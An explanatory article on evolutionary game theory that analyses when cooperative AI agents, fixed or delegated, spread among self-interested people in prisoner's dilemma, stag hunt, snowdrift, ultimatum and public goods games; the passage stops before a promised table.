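# Cooperative AI agents among self-interested people: when they gain a foothold, what partial adoption does, and whether it lasts

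## How a rare cooperative strategy can spread or die out

People hand more and more decisions to artificial agents, and they also deal with agents that others control. Many of these decisions are social dilemmas, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, though everyone would do better if everyone cooperated. A developer can build a *cooperative agent*, which takes the action that helps the group, either always or under stated conditions. If everyone used one, most of the dilemma would disappear, but adoption cannot start with everyone at once. It depends on whether a person would use a cooperative agent while most other people, or their agents, do not cooperate. If a few people do use one, others may follow them, exploit them or ignore them.

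Researchers mostly study this question with evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in the 1970s. Individuals follow strategies, meet one another and earn payoffs, and strategies that earn more become more common. This evolution need not be genetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that social scientists often use "evolution" to mean cultural change, in which people switch from one way of behaving to another. A strategy *invades* when it starts rare in a population that uses another strategy and then grows.

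### The games and the copying

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-person social dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each receive R (the reward), and two defectors each receive P (the punishment). If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, since T > R and P > S, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

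The donation game is a simpler special case. A player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player receives b, where b is larger than c. That gives T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves c no matter what the other player does.

Payoffs alone do not fix how a population changes. For that a model needs a rule for how strategies gain and lose followers, and the most common one is the replicator dynamics:

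$$\dot{x} = x(\pi_x - \bar{\pi})$$

Here $x$ is the share of the population that uses a strategy, $\pi_x$ is the strategy's average payoff, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average payoff across the whole population. The equation can arise from people copying one another, not only from biological reproduction. Suppose each person occasionally picks somebody at random, compares payoffs and, if the other person earned more, switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Schlag (1998) with showing that this copying rule yields the replicator dynamics. In a prisoner's dilemma that randomly matched people play once, cooperators always earn less than the average, so their share shrinks towards zero from any mixed start.

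That version of copying never goes wrong: nobody imitates a person who is doing worse. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, relaxed this with a formula from statistical physics, the Fermi function. A person compares payoffs with one randomly chosen other and copies that other's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{other} - \pi_{own})}}$$

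The parameter β, called the *intensity of selection*, sets how strongly differences in payoff affect whom people copy. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the payoffs. If the other person is ahead by one unit, the chance is about 52% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and practically 100% at β = 10. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the payoffs. For a large population and small β, the rule reduces to the replicator dynamics.

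β matters a great deal in a small population. One game that Traulsen and colleagues simulated has R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, which is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 after adding 2 to every payoff. They used a population of 20 and summed each player's payoff over all meetings, so a cooperator always trails a defector by 21 units. At β = 0.01, their formula gives a lone cooperator a roughly 0.4% chance of taking over the population, compared with 5% if payoffs had no effect on copying. At β = 0.1, the chance is effectively zero. A lower β makes copying less reliable, which helps cooperation in this game only by weakening the pressure against it.

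### Tit for tat among defectors

When the game is repeated, a player can respond to what the other did. In an example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the same two players meet again with probability 0.9 after each round, so they play 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. It is the textbook example of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with those who cooperate or are expected to.

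Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, or 30 in total. Two defectors each earn 1 per round, or 10 in total. When tit for tat meets a constant defector, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine or so that follow, for a total of 9. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. The table also includes an unconditional cooperator.

| Payoff to | against tit for tat | against constant defection | against unconditional cooperation |
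|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose a few unconditional cooperators enter a population of defectors, making up a share x of the total, and everyone meets at random. A cooperator earns 30x on average. A defector earns 50x from the cooperators and 10(1 − x) from the other defectors, for a total of 10 + 40x. Defectors earn more at every value of x, so unconditional cooperators never invade under random meeting, and adding more of them raises the defectors' average earnings.

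If the newcomers play tit for tat, they earn 9 + 21x and the defectors earn 10 + 4x. Tit for tat earns more when 17x > 1, which happens when its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. Below this threshold, called the *invasion barrier*, its share shrinks, and above it, its share grows until everyone plays tit for tat. The barrier depends heavily on how long relationships last. With n rounds on average, it is 1/(2n − 3), so at three rounds tit for tat needs more than a third of the population to grow, and at two rounds no share is large enough.

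Maynard Smith calls a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if it earns more against itself than any rare newcomer earns against it, or, where those payoffs tie, if it earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Constant defection meets this definition against both newcomers in the table, because it earns 10 against itself while they earn 9 and 0 against it. A single tit-for-tat player in a large population of defectors therefore does worse than its neighbours, although tit-for-tat players would do better than the defectors if they made up 6% of the population.

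Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, and William Hamilton, a biologist, proposed that tit for tat can reach 6% of the population if the newcomers who play it don't meet people at random. Suppose they are a tiny part of the population but have a proportion p of their meetings with one another, because they live in the same place, work in the same firm or deal through the same platform. A newcomer then earns 30p + 9(1 − p), while the defectors, who almost never meet a newcomer, still earn 10. Tit for tat does better when 21p > 1, so a cluster can invade if more than 1/21 of its meetings, or just under 5%, are between its own members, however small its share of the population. For n rounds the condition is p > 1/(2n + 1), so with a hundred rounds about one internal meeting in 200 is enough.

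This is generally called *assortment*, the degree to which cooperators meet cooperation more often than defectors do. With enough assortment, even unconditional cooperators can spread in a population of defectors, but more than a third of their meetings must be with each other (30p > 10). Their advantage shrinks as they spread, because defectors then meet more of them, while tit for tat's advantage grows. A conditional strategy needs so little assortment because it loses only one round to each defector.

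A cluster of tit for tat players can invade a population of defectors, even though a lone one cannot. Once tit for tat has taken over, defectors cannot return in the same way. A lone defector earns 14 against tit for tat players, who earn 30 with each other. Defectors in a cluster do even worse, because they earn only 10 from meeting each other.

Tit for tat is also vulnerable to unconditional cooperators. In the table, an unconditional cooperator earns 30 in a population of tit for tat, the same as the residents, and 30 against its own kind. Tit for tat therefore fails the second half of the stability test. Nothing drives the unconditional cooperators out, and they do better than tit for tat if players sometimes make mistakes. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes how one accidental defection can start a long feud between two tit-for-tat players.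 Unconditional cooperators avoid the feud and take over, and then defectors take over from them. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* states the general lesson in its title. A population that can resist defectors may therefore still lose to them if unconditional cooperators spread first.

### The one-third law

The calculations so far assume an infinite population, in which a strategy that earns less always shrinks. In a finite population, a lone newcomer's strategy can spread by chance even if it earns less. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) studies a population of constant size N in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness and each offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Selection favours a newcomer if its probability of taking over the population is greater than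 1/N, which is the probability for a newcomer whose strategy has no effect on its fitness.

The *one-third law* covers pairs of strategies that are each the best reply to themselves. If people meet at random in pairs, the population is large and selection is weak, then selection favours a lone newcomer taking over whenever its strategy's invasion barrier, the share of the population it must exceed to do better than the resident strategy, is below one third. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) reports an intuitive explanation for this threshold: on average, an individual interacts with residents twice as often as with newcomers.

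With a barrier of 1/17, tit for tat qualifies easily. Nowak and colleagues used the same payoffs and an average of ten rounds, and by their formula a population of four is large enough if selection is sufficiently weak. With three players, tit for tat narrowly fails to qualify, because helping a competitor is a real handicap in so small a population. For any given strength of selection, the newcomer's chance of taking over goes to zero as the population grows.

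A rare strategy that selection favours can still be very likely to die out. In the population of 100 defectors that *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* examines, one tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer, and dies out almost 99 times in 100.

The law also depends heavily on its conditions. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), the simple link to the invasion barrier disappears when more than two players interact at once, and under strong selection the infinite-population test applies again. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found in simulations that the law can fail when the population's size changes. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) shows that in a population split into local groups, the law holds within each group but not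 for the whole population. People who deal mostly with their own circle and pay close attention to who is doing well are far from meeting these conditions, so the invasion barrier and the amount of assortment are probably better guides for them.

### Agents that stay and agents that people can drop

Everything so far applies to any strategy, whoever or whatever carries it out. Artificial agents add a distinction that matters for entry, gain and survival. A *fixed agent* stays in the population and never changes its rule, whatever it earns. A *delegated agent* acts for a person who chose it and can stop using it.

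Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, separate research on fixed agents from research on delegation. In the work on fixed agents, modellers place hard-coded players among people who adapt and ask how the people's behaviour shifts. In the work on delegation, the choice to use an agent is itself the behaviour that evolves, and the important questions are when people hand over a decision, to which system and on what terms.

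In the worked example, suppose an operator puts fixed tit-for-tat agents into a population of defectors who meet at random. If the agents make up more than 1/17 of the population, a person who switches to tit for tat earns more than one who keeps defecting, and the strategy spreads as others copy it. If they make up less, nobody switches, but the agents remain and the operator can add more. When delegated agents are below that threshold, their share falls further, because their users earn less than their neighbours and some of them notice and stop using the agents.

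A fixed agent can lose money indefinitely only if its owner accepts the loss, but a model that takes the agents' share as given leaves the owner out. Han and colleagues point out a related omission in most models, which treat artificial agents as independent of each other even though real ones may belong to one company or serve one interest group. If a company's agents recognised and favoured each other, they would have the kind of assortment that lets a cluster of cooperators invade, but the same coordination would also help agents built for less friendly purposes.

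### Two meanings of "better off"

Whether cooperative delegated agents spread or die out depends on whether their users gain, and "gain" has two easily confused meanings. An *adopter* is someone who uses a cooperative delegated agent, and a *non-adopter* is someone who does not. An adopter has an *absolute gain* if they end up better off than if nobody had adopted, and a *relative gain* if they end up better off than the non-adopters in the same population.

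In this example, the delegated agents play tit for tat, non-adopters defect, and everyone meets at random. If nobody adopts, everyone earns 10. If a share x of people adopt, then by the earlier formulas adopters earn 9 + 21x and non-adopters earn 10 + 4x.

| Share of adopters | Adopters earn | Non-adopters earn | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.84 | 10.16 | no | no |
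| 5% | 10.05 | 10.20 | yes | no |
| 10% | 11.10 | 10.40 | yes | yes |

The absolute gain begins at a share of 1/21 and the relative gain only at 1/17. The first threshold is the same as in the cluster argument because in both cases a newcomer has to earn more than the 10 that defectors earn when there are no newcomers. The two thresholds are close together in this game but can be far apart in others. Between them, everyone is better off than before, and the non-adopters have gained the most. They are *free-riding*, which means they benefit from other people's cooperation without cooperating themselves. Here they do it by earning 5 in the first round against every adopter they meet.

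What happens at 5% then depends on how people decide. If they copy whoever is doing better, the adopters disappear, even though the arrangement was making everyone better off. The Fermi rule uses only the difference between two payoffs, so a benefit that reaches everybody equally has no effect on who copies whom. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) relies on this property to get its simple formulas. Here, adopters trail by 0.15, and the improvement on the original 10 does not enter the calculation.

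Other people, whether or not they also look at their neighbours' results, consider whether they would do better with the agent or without it, given the people they deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dynamic of this kind, the Smith dynamic, in which a person compares the expected payoff of the current strategy with that of the alternatives in the present state of the population. The person holds everyone else's behaviour constant and compares adopting with not adopting against the same opponents, which is different from asking whether adopting brings an absolute gain.

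In a large population with random meetings, people who copy others and people who weigh their options make the same choice, because everybody faces the same mix of opponents and one person's switch does not change it. At 5% adoption, for example, a careful reasoner would refuse the agent, just as a copier would. The two groups choose differently in at least two situations that matter in practice.

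In a very small group, copying the more successful person can lead to a different choice than weighing one's own options. Suppose one of two people has a tit-for-tat agent and the other defects. The adopter earns 9 and the defector 14, so if either copies the more successful, the adopter gives up the agent. If the defector instead weighs the options against this opponent, he or she should adopt, because cooperating would earn 30 rather than 14. The adopter, weighing the same way, should quit, because defecting would earn 10 rather than 9, so the outcome depends a good deal on who moves first. Copiers in a small group treat a loss that helps a rival even more as a reason to stop, and they overlook what their own cooperation could bring. The effect fades as the population grows.

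The other is a cluster of adopters who have, say, a fifth of their meetings with each other and the rest with defectors. They earn 13.2 on average, while the defectors around them earn 10. An outsider who copies more successful people will therefore adopt the agent. One who weighs the options will decline, because all of his or her own partners are defectors, against whom the agent earns 9 and defecting earns 10. The copier has mistaken the advantage of belonging to the cluster for an advantage of the agent. Whether copying spreads cooperation from the cluster depends on whether the person who copies the agent also gets the adopter's partners.

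A model in which people copy others and a model in which they reason can lead to opposite conclusions, even with identical payoffs. Absolute gain drives neither kind of individual decision, but it matters to someone who decides for the whole group at once, such as a regulator, a platform or a set of neighbours signing one contract.

### Three questions for every case

Researchers have put cooperative agents among players of the prisoner's dilemma, contributors to a common fund, people who track each other's reputations, households sharing a power supply, people who can make binding commitments, drivers on the same roads, and language models playing against each other. These cases can be compared by asking when cooperative agents gain a foothold, what partial adoption does, and whether it lasts.

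Cooperation can enter through a delegated agent if the first few users do well enough to keep it and attract others. If there is an invasion barrier, they need enough assortment to get past it. A fixed agent is in the population by assumption, so the question is whether any person changes behaviour because of it.

To determine who gains when only some people adopt cooperative agents, we need to know the adopters' payoff, the non-adopters' payoff and what everyone earned before. Many disagreements about whether cooperative agents are beneficial arise because people leave out the earlier earnings.

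A mixture of strategies cannot last forever in a finite population where people only copy each other, because eventually everyone will use the same strategy. But in games where each strategy does best when it is rare, Traulsen and colleagues found that the time this takes can become arbitrarily long as selection grows stronger, so the mixture may persist beyond the participants' lifetimes.

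## AI players with fixed rules in a prisoner's dilemma population

Tit for tat has no earlier move to respond to in a population of strangers who play the prisoner's dilemma only once. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) adds AI agents with fixed rules to such a population. It compares *Samaritan* AIs, which cooperate with everyone, including defectors, with *Discriminatory* AIs, which cooperate only with people who cooperate.

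The population consists of N people and M AIs who meet at random. From time to time, a person picks a random member of the population, human or AI, and copies its behaviour with the Fermi probability. The model assumes that a Discriminatory AI always correctly predicts what its partner will do. The calculations below are for a very large population in which AIs make up a share α. Unless other payoffs are given, they use the donation game, in which a cooperator loses c and its partner gains b.

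### Samaritans as role models

Samaritans give people no added incentive to cooperate. Anyone who meets one receives the benefit b, whether they cooperate or defect, and a defector still saves the cost c. Adding Samaritans therefore raises everyone's payoff equally, and cooperators still earn exactly c less than defectors. Samaritans can change people's behaviour only if people copy them.

The size of this effect follows from counting who switches. Let x be the share of people who cooperate. A defector who looks around finds a cooperator with probability (1 − α)x + α, where the second term is the Samaritans, and copies that cooperator with probability 1/(1 + e^{βc}). A cooperator finds a defector with probability (1 − α)(1 − x) and copies with the higher probability e^{βc}/(1 + e^{βc}). The number of cooperators grows when the first kind of switch is more frequent than the second, which simplifies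 to

$$\alpha > (1-\alpha)\,x\,(e^{\beta c}-1)$$

The right side is zero when nobody cooperates and rises with x. A few people will therefore always start to cooperate, and their number grows until the two sides are equal or until everyone cooperates. Full cooperation is stable if the inequality still holds at x = 1, which means

$$\alpha > 1 - e^{-\beta c}$$

In a general prisoner's dilemma, T − R replaces c in this condition, because a lone defector in a population of cooperators gains T − R. When this gap is one unit, the threshold depends on β as follows.

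| β | Chance that a defector copies a cooperator who earns 1 less | Share of Samaritans needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% |

At β = 0.1, one Samaritan for every nine or ten people is enough. But at this β, people copy a worse-off neighbour almost as readily as a better-off one, which gives a large advantage to any behaviour with a block of permanent adherents. Machines that always defected would spread defection in the same way. At β = 5, Samaritans would have to make up almost the whole population, leaving hardly any people whose cooperation could matter.

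Below the threshold, cooperators and defectors coexist, and cooperators make up a share α/[(1 − α)(e^{βc} − 1)] of the people. For c = 1 and β = 1, that is 6% of people when Samaritans make up 10% of the population, 25% when they make up 30%, and 58% when they make up 50%. This mixture is stable as long as the Samaritans stay, because defectors always have a cooperator to copy.

### Discriminatory AIs and the c/b threshold

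A person who cooperates with a Discriminatory AI earns b − c, and a person who defects against it earns nothing. Against other people, defecting still saves c. On average, a cooperator therefore does better than a defector by α(b − c) − (1 − α)c, or αb − c. Cooperation spreads when

$$\alpha > c/b$$

The AIs must make up half of the population if b is twice c, a fifth if b is five times c, and a tenth if b is ten times c. The number of people already cooperating doesn't matter, and neither does β, which only affects how quickly people switch. Copying the AIs adds nothing, since a Discriminatory AI treats each person as that person treats it. (In a group game with several partners at once, an agent cannot mirror all of them.)

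The single threshold is specific to the donation game. In a general prisoner's dilemma, the first cooperators do better than the defectors around them if α > (P − S)/(R − S), while full cooperation is stable if α > (T − R)/(T − P). In a one-shot game with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation can start to spread when Discriminatory AIs exceed a third of the population, but everyone ends up cooperating only when they exceed half. When they make up 40%, a third of the people end up cooperating.

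In the donation game, Samaritans need the smaller share when 1 − e^{−βc} is below c/b, and Discriminatory AIs do otherwise. The switch comes at βc ≈ 0.69 when b is twice c and at βc ≈ 0.22 when b is five times c. This agrees with the main result of Zimmaro and colleagues, that Samaritans promote more cooperation at low intensities of selection and Discriminatory AIs at high ones. They call these slow-moving and fast-moving societies, which is slightly misleading because a society could change its habits quickly while paying no attention to payoffs.

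Perfect recognition is a strong assumption, but the result degrades gradually without it. Suppose the AI mistakes cooperators for defectors and vice versa, each with probability ε. A cooperator's advantage then falls to α(1 − 2ε)b − c, so the threshold rises to c/[(1 − 2ε)b]. With b = 5c, the threshold is 20% if the AI makes no errors, 25% if it errs 10% of the time, and 40% if it errs 25% of the time.

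### Who gains and who pays

Without any AIs, everyone in the donation game ends up defecting and earns zero. With c = 1, b = 2 and β = 1, and Samaritan AIs making up 30% of the population, a quarter of the people cooperate. Defectors earn about 0.95 on average, and cooperators about −0.05. Nearly all of the benefit therefore goes to free-riders, while cooperators do slightly worse than they would without AIs.

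The Samaritans' operator loses about 0.5 on average per meeting with a person, because it gives up 1 each time and gets 2 back only if the person cooperates. A Samaritan breaks even with people only when the share of them who cooperate reaches c/b.

A Discriminatory AI earns b − c from every cooperator and nothing from defectors, so its operator never loses from a meeting. If such AIs make up 60% of the same population, everyone eventually cooperates and earns 1. But someone has to deploy that many AIs before any person has a reason to cooperate. At 30%, the AIs have no lasting effect, and the remaining cooperators die out.

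If the operator withdrew the machines, neither kind of cooperation would last long, because the population would be back in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma and defection would spread again.

### If people do not copy machines

The Samaritan result depends entirely on people being willing to imitate machines. If people copy only other people, they don't compare their payoffs with the Samaritans'. Cooperators then keep earning c less than defectors, and cooperation disappears whatever the share of Samaritans.

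Partial reluctance to copy machines also raises the share of Samaritan machines needed for full cooperation. If people copy a machine half as readily as a person with the same earnings, and c = 1, the share rises from 10% to 17% of all players at β = 0.1, where people mostly ignore payoffs, and from 63% to 77% at β = 1. If they copy machines a tenth as readily, the shares are 51% and 95%.

People might also treat machines differently from other people in a way that helps cooperation. Zimmaro and colleagues found that cooperation increases when people can recognise AIs and disregard how well they perform. A Samaritan earns less than a defector, so people who compare payoffs are normally less inclined to copy it. If people instead copy it with probability one half, while still comparing payoffs with one another, the threshold at β = 5 drops from 99% to 66%, and it never exceeds two thirds however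 large β becomes. This would require people to admire the machine's conduct without caring that it earns less. The experiment with 1,152 participants in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* gives some reason to doubt that they would, because agents with a cooperative persona drew less cooperation from people than human partners did.

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, rule out copying of machines in their basic model. They place bots at random on a network where everybody has k neighbours, plays only with them and copies only the human ones. One type of bot rewards cooperators with R and gives defectors P, which is what a Discriminatory AI does. For weak selection they derived the share of such bots above which people cooperate more than half the time in the long run:

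$$p^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{(c/b)\,k - 1}{k-1}\right)$$

With many neighbours, this threshold approaches c/b, the same as when everyone meets at random. With few neighbours it is much lower, because cooperators on a network already tend to be next to other cooperators. With k = 4 neighbours and c/b = 2/7, bots need to hold only about 5% of the positions, compared with 29% under random meeting.

The more general formula also covers bots that always cooperate. If the network alone doesn't favour cooperation, no share of these bots is large enough to make it favoured. This is expected, because a defector earns c more than a cooperator against such a bot, and nobody can copy the bot.

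Bots that give nothing to anyone can help cooperation on a network, though in the same example they need to make up about 17% of the population. They have the same effect as empty positions, leaving each person with fewer human neighbours and reducing contact between cooperators and defectors. But too many bots of either type keep cooperators apart. In simulations with 800 positions, Fu and colleagues found the most cooperation when bots held 40% to 50% of them.

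On networks, adding cooperative bots does not always help and can even reduce cooperation. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated 100,000 players on a grid with eight neighbours each. The simulated people could copy the bots, nine tenths of which always cooperated. When the temptation to defect was small enough for clusters of cooperators to survive without help, adding bots reduced cooperation among the people. When it was larger, the bots helped a little, but fewer than 10% of people cooperated even if half the players were bots. These results are for strong selection. A likely explanation is that a defector next to an ordinary cooperator soon loses the gains from exploiting it, because that neighbour starts defecting too, while a defector next to a bot that always cooperates can exploit it forever.

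The harm depends on how people choose, though. In another version, each player had a probability of cooperating, used it to choose an action at random in every game, and earned the payoff of that action. People copied each other's probabilities, and the bots now increased cooperation on the grid. When players met at random, Si and colleagues found that the bots helped only if selection was weak, whichever way people chose.

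### Stag hunt and snowdrift

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares it with two games where the better choice depends on the other player. In a *stag hunt* (R > T > P > S), it is best to do the same as the other player. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who tries alone catches nothing. In a *snowdrift* game (T > R > S > P), it is best to do the opposite. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer that the other clear it, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

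Their fixed agents cooperate with a set probability, and in the main analysis people copy only people. What matters is then the share z of all players, human and artificial, who cooperate. Cooperating earns more than defecting by

$$\pi_C - \pi_D = z\,(R - T - S + P) + S - P$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, this is negative for every z between 0 and 1, so the agents can change how fast people turn to defection but not the outcome. When Guo and colleagues also let people copy the agents, cooperative agents helped if imitation was weak (β = 1) and made almost no difference if it was strong (β = 100). This fits the Samaritan threshold. At the study's temptation of T − R = 0.3, always-cooperating agents would need to be 26% of the population under weak imitation and practically all of it under strong imitation.

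In a stag hunt, people do better by cooperating once the share z of always-cooperating agents passes a threshold, which is the invasion barrier from the first section. With R = 1, T = 0.6, P = 0 and S = −0.2, the threshold is one third. Above it, every person does better by cooperating, however few other people do so. Once everyone cooperates, the operator can remove the agents, because nobody gains by defecting from a population of cooperators. Repeated play between tit for tat and constant defection is also a stag hunt, so fixed tit-for-tat agents above a share of 1/17 could start cooperation that would continue without them.

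In the snowdrift game with R = 1, T = 1.2, P = 0 and S = 0.5, about 71% of people cooperate if there are no agents. Adding agents that always cooperate makes people cooperate less, and once these agents exceed 71% of the population, no person cooperates. Agents that always defect have the opposite effect, and if they make up 29% of the population, every person cooperates.

Guo and colleagues conclude that defecting agents can promote cooperation in this game, but their measure counts only cooperation by people. As long as some people cooperate and others defect, the share of all players who cooperate (z) stays at 71% whatever the agents do, because people adjust until both choices give them the same payoff. Each cooperating agent replaces a cooperating person, and people's average payoff is 0.86 whether the agents cooperate or defect.

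Beyond that range, human cooperation and human welfare move in opposite directions. Suppose there are four agents for every person. If the agents always defect, all the people cooperate and earn 0.60 each. If the agents always cooperate, all the people defect and earn 0.96. A developer who judged the agents by how many people they got to shovel would choose the ones that leave people worse off. (Whoever runs the cooperating agents bears part of the cost, as with Samaritans.)

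The agents' positions also matter. Guo and colleagues found that on a network where a few members have very many connections, ten agents could noticeably raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt if they occupied the ten best-connected positions. Ten agents in random positions had little influence. A threshold stated as a share of the population is therefore a poor guide for such networks, at least when the operator can choose where to put the agents.

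### Fixed roles and unequal power

All of these games treat the players as interchangeable, whereas employers and applicants, or platforms and sellers, have different roles. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies such roles with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the model, 100 people are always proposers, and each offers either 50% or 10%. Another 100 are always receivers, and each either accepts any offer or insists on 50%. People copy others in their own role, including AIs.

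Like the Samaritan, an AI proposer that always offers half treats everyone equally well, so receivers gain nothing by insisting on half. An AI receiver that rejects every low offer also follows a fixed rule, but it penalizes only the proposers who make low offers. Song and colleagues found that strict AI receivers lead to fairness among both human proposers and human receivers, while generous AI proposers lead to it at best among human proposers, and not even there when selection is strong.

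They then designed a Discriminatory AI proposer, which offers half only to receivers who would reject a smaller offer, so receivers gain by being demanding. At β = 100, they report that about 8 such proposers are enough for fairness to prevail, whereas at least 58 strict receivers are needed.

The ranking is convincing, but both counts are probably too low. With 58 strict AI receivers among 158, a low offer succeeds 63% of the time and earns 0.57 on average, more than the 0.50 from a fair offer. At β = 100, people almost always notice such a gap. The change occurs at about 76 strict receivers and 13 Discriminatory proposers under the article's own transition formulas. The difference may arise because, at this β, the formulas compare probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, some too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

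Their tests over many payoffs and values of β also show a drawback of conditioning. Fairness took over almost completely in about 88% of the cases with unconditional AIs, but in about 50% of those with Discriminatory proposers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first set of tests included up to 100 AIs in each role and the second had AIs only among the proposers. Even so, the success of Discriminatory proposers depends more on the payoffs, particularly on a large enough difference between the fair and the low offer.

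Inequality can undermine cooperation between people even without AIs. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (2025) combines evolutionary game theory with simulations of repeated prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games, and reports that cooperation declines in both as power becomes more unequal. Strategies that take account of who is more powerful have an advantage in the snowdrift game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The players are all people, so the result isn't direct evidence about AIs, but it is a reason not to apply one c/b threshold to everybody. A person who weighs the options gains by cooperating among Discriminatory AIs only if α exceeds their own c/b. Someone who faces the same cost but benefits half as much from being helped needs twice as many of these AIs.

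### The ceiling on cooperation among copiers

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, proved a theorem that helps to explain why so much depends on the details of how people copy. Their model has no fixed agents. People revise their behaviour by comparing payoffs with one another, and occasionally switch at random with no bias towards either choice. If every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, on average at most half of the people cooperate in the long run. The theorem covers the Fermi copying rule, among others.

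The proof first assumes that everyone earns the same payoff. Cooperation and defection are then interchangeable, so each has an average share of one half. Under the real payoffs, every switch to defection is at least as likely as before and every switch to cooperation is no more likely, so the average share of cooperators is at most one half.

Foster and colleagues found in simulations that the ceiling holds even when cooperating is in each person's own interest. Suppose two people can each put 1 into a fund that is tripled and split equally. Contributing 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor, so each does better by contributing, whatever the other does. If only one contributes, the contributor nets 0.5 and the free-rider gets 1.5. The free-rider would have netted 2 by contributing too, but a copier sees only that the free-rider is ahead. Foster and colleagues also showed that people can exceed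 the ceiling if they compare their payoff with what they themselves could have earned.

Samaritan and Discriminatory AIs get past the ceiling by violating different premises of the theorem. Samaritans break the symmetry between the two behaviours, since some cooperators never switch while every defector can. They therefore work best at β = 0, where any positive share of them eventually makes everyone cooperate. Discriminatory AIs remove the defectors' earnings advantage if α exceeds c/b.

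The case for Samaritans is weaker if people weigh their own options instead of copying others. In the one-shot donation game, such a person always gains c by defecting, whether or not Samaritans are present. With Discriminatory AIs, the same person gains αb − c by cooperating, which is exactly the payoff difference a copier sees between cooperators and defectors. The c/b threshold is therefore the same for both ways of deciding, which makes it much safer to rely on than the Samaritan threshold.

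## AI agents in a public goods game under three rules

In the donation game, an AI meets one person at a time and can treat each person differently. Many social dilemmas instead involve a group that shares something, such as a fishery or a road, so that each contribution benefits everyone. The standard model is the *public goods game*, in which each of k + 1 players either puts 1 into a common fund or keeps it. The organiser multiplies the fund by r and splits it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

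Suppose n of the other k players contribute. A player who also contributes earns r(n + 1)/(k + 1) − 1, and one who withholds earns rn/(k + 1). Contributing is therefore better by

$$\frac{r}{k+1} - 1$$

A selfish player contributes only if r is at least k + 1, however many others contribute. But everyone earns r − 1 if all contribute and nothing if nobody does, so there is a dilemma whenever r is between 1 and k + 1. In a group of five with r = 3, each contribution of 1 is worth 3 to the group, but the contributor gets back only 0.6.

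### The three rules in simulation

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated 1,024 players, who stand for people, in groups of five. Each player starts with a one-half probability of contributing. In every generation, each player takes several turns as the central player of a group, and only the central player's earnings count. Players who earn more leave more successors, and a successor occasionally gets a new random probability of contributing. The simulation runs for 10,000 generations. *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *npj Complexity* on 25 February 2026.

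Hintze and Adami replaced a share ρ of the central player's four neighbours with AIs. The AIs are fixed, and nobody can copy them because successors come only from players. The study tried three rules for the AIs and measured the multiplier at which players contribute more than half the time.

Under the first rule, AIs always contribute. The players' threshold stays at r = 5, and total contributions rise only because the AIs contribute. This follows from the subtraction above, because n drops out of it. The result also agrees with what happens to Samaritans when people don't copy machines.

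Under the second rule, each player has another inherited probability, which sets how often the AIs around that player contribute. Players soon evolve to make the AIs always contribute while withholding themselves, and the threshold again stays at 5. Players evolve this way because, in the model, the AI bears the cost of its contribution and the player who controls it bears none. Hintze and Adami give the example of a driver who could program other people's cars to let him or her merge. If the controllers bore this cost, they would set the AIs to withhold, for the same reason that they withhold themselves. The rule is therefore a poor model of delegated agents, whose users normally bear the costs.

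Under the third rule, AIs mimic the central player, and the threshold falls. The table shows what each rule means for a group of five with one AI, assuming that the AI's owner receives an equal share of the fund. (The simulation doesn't count the AIs' earnings.)

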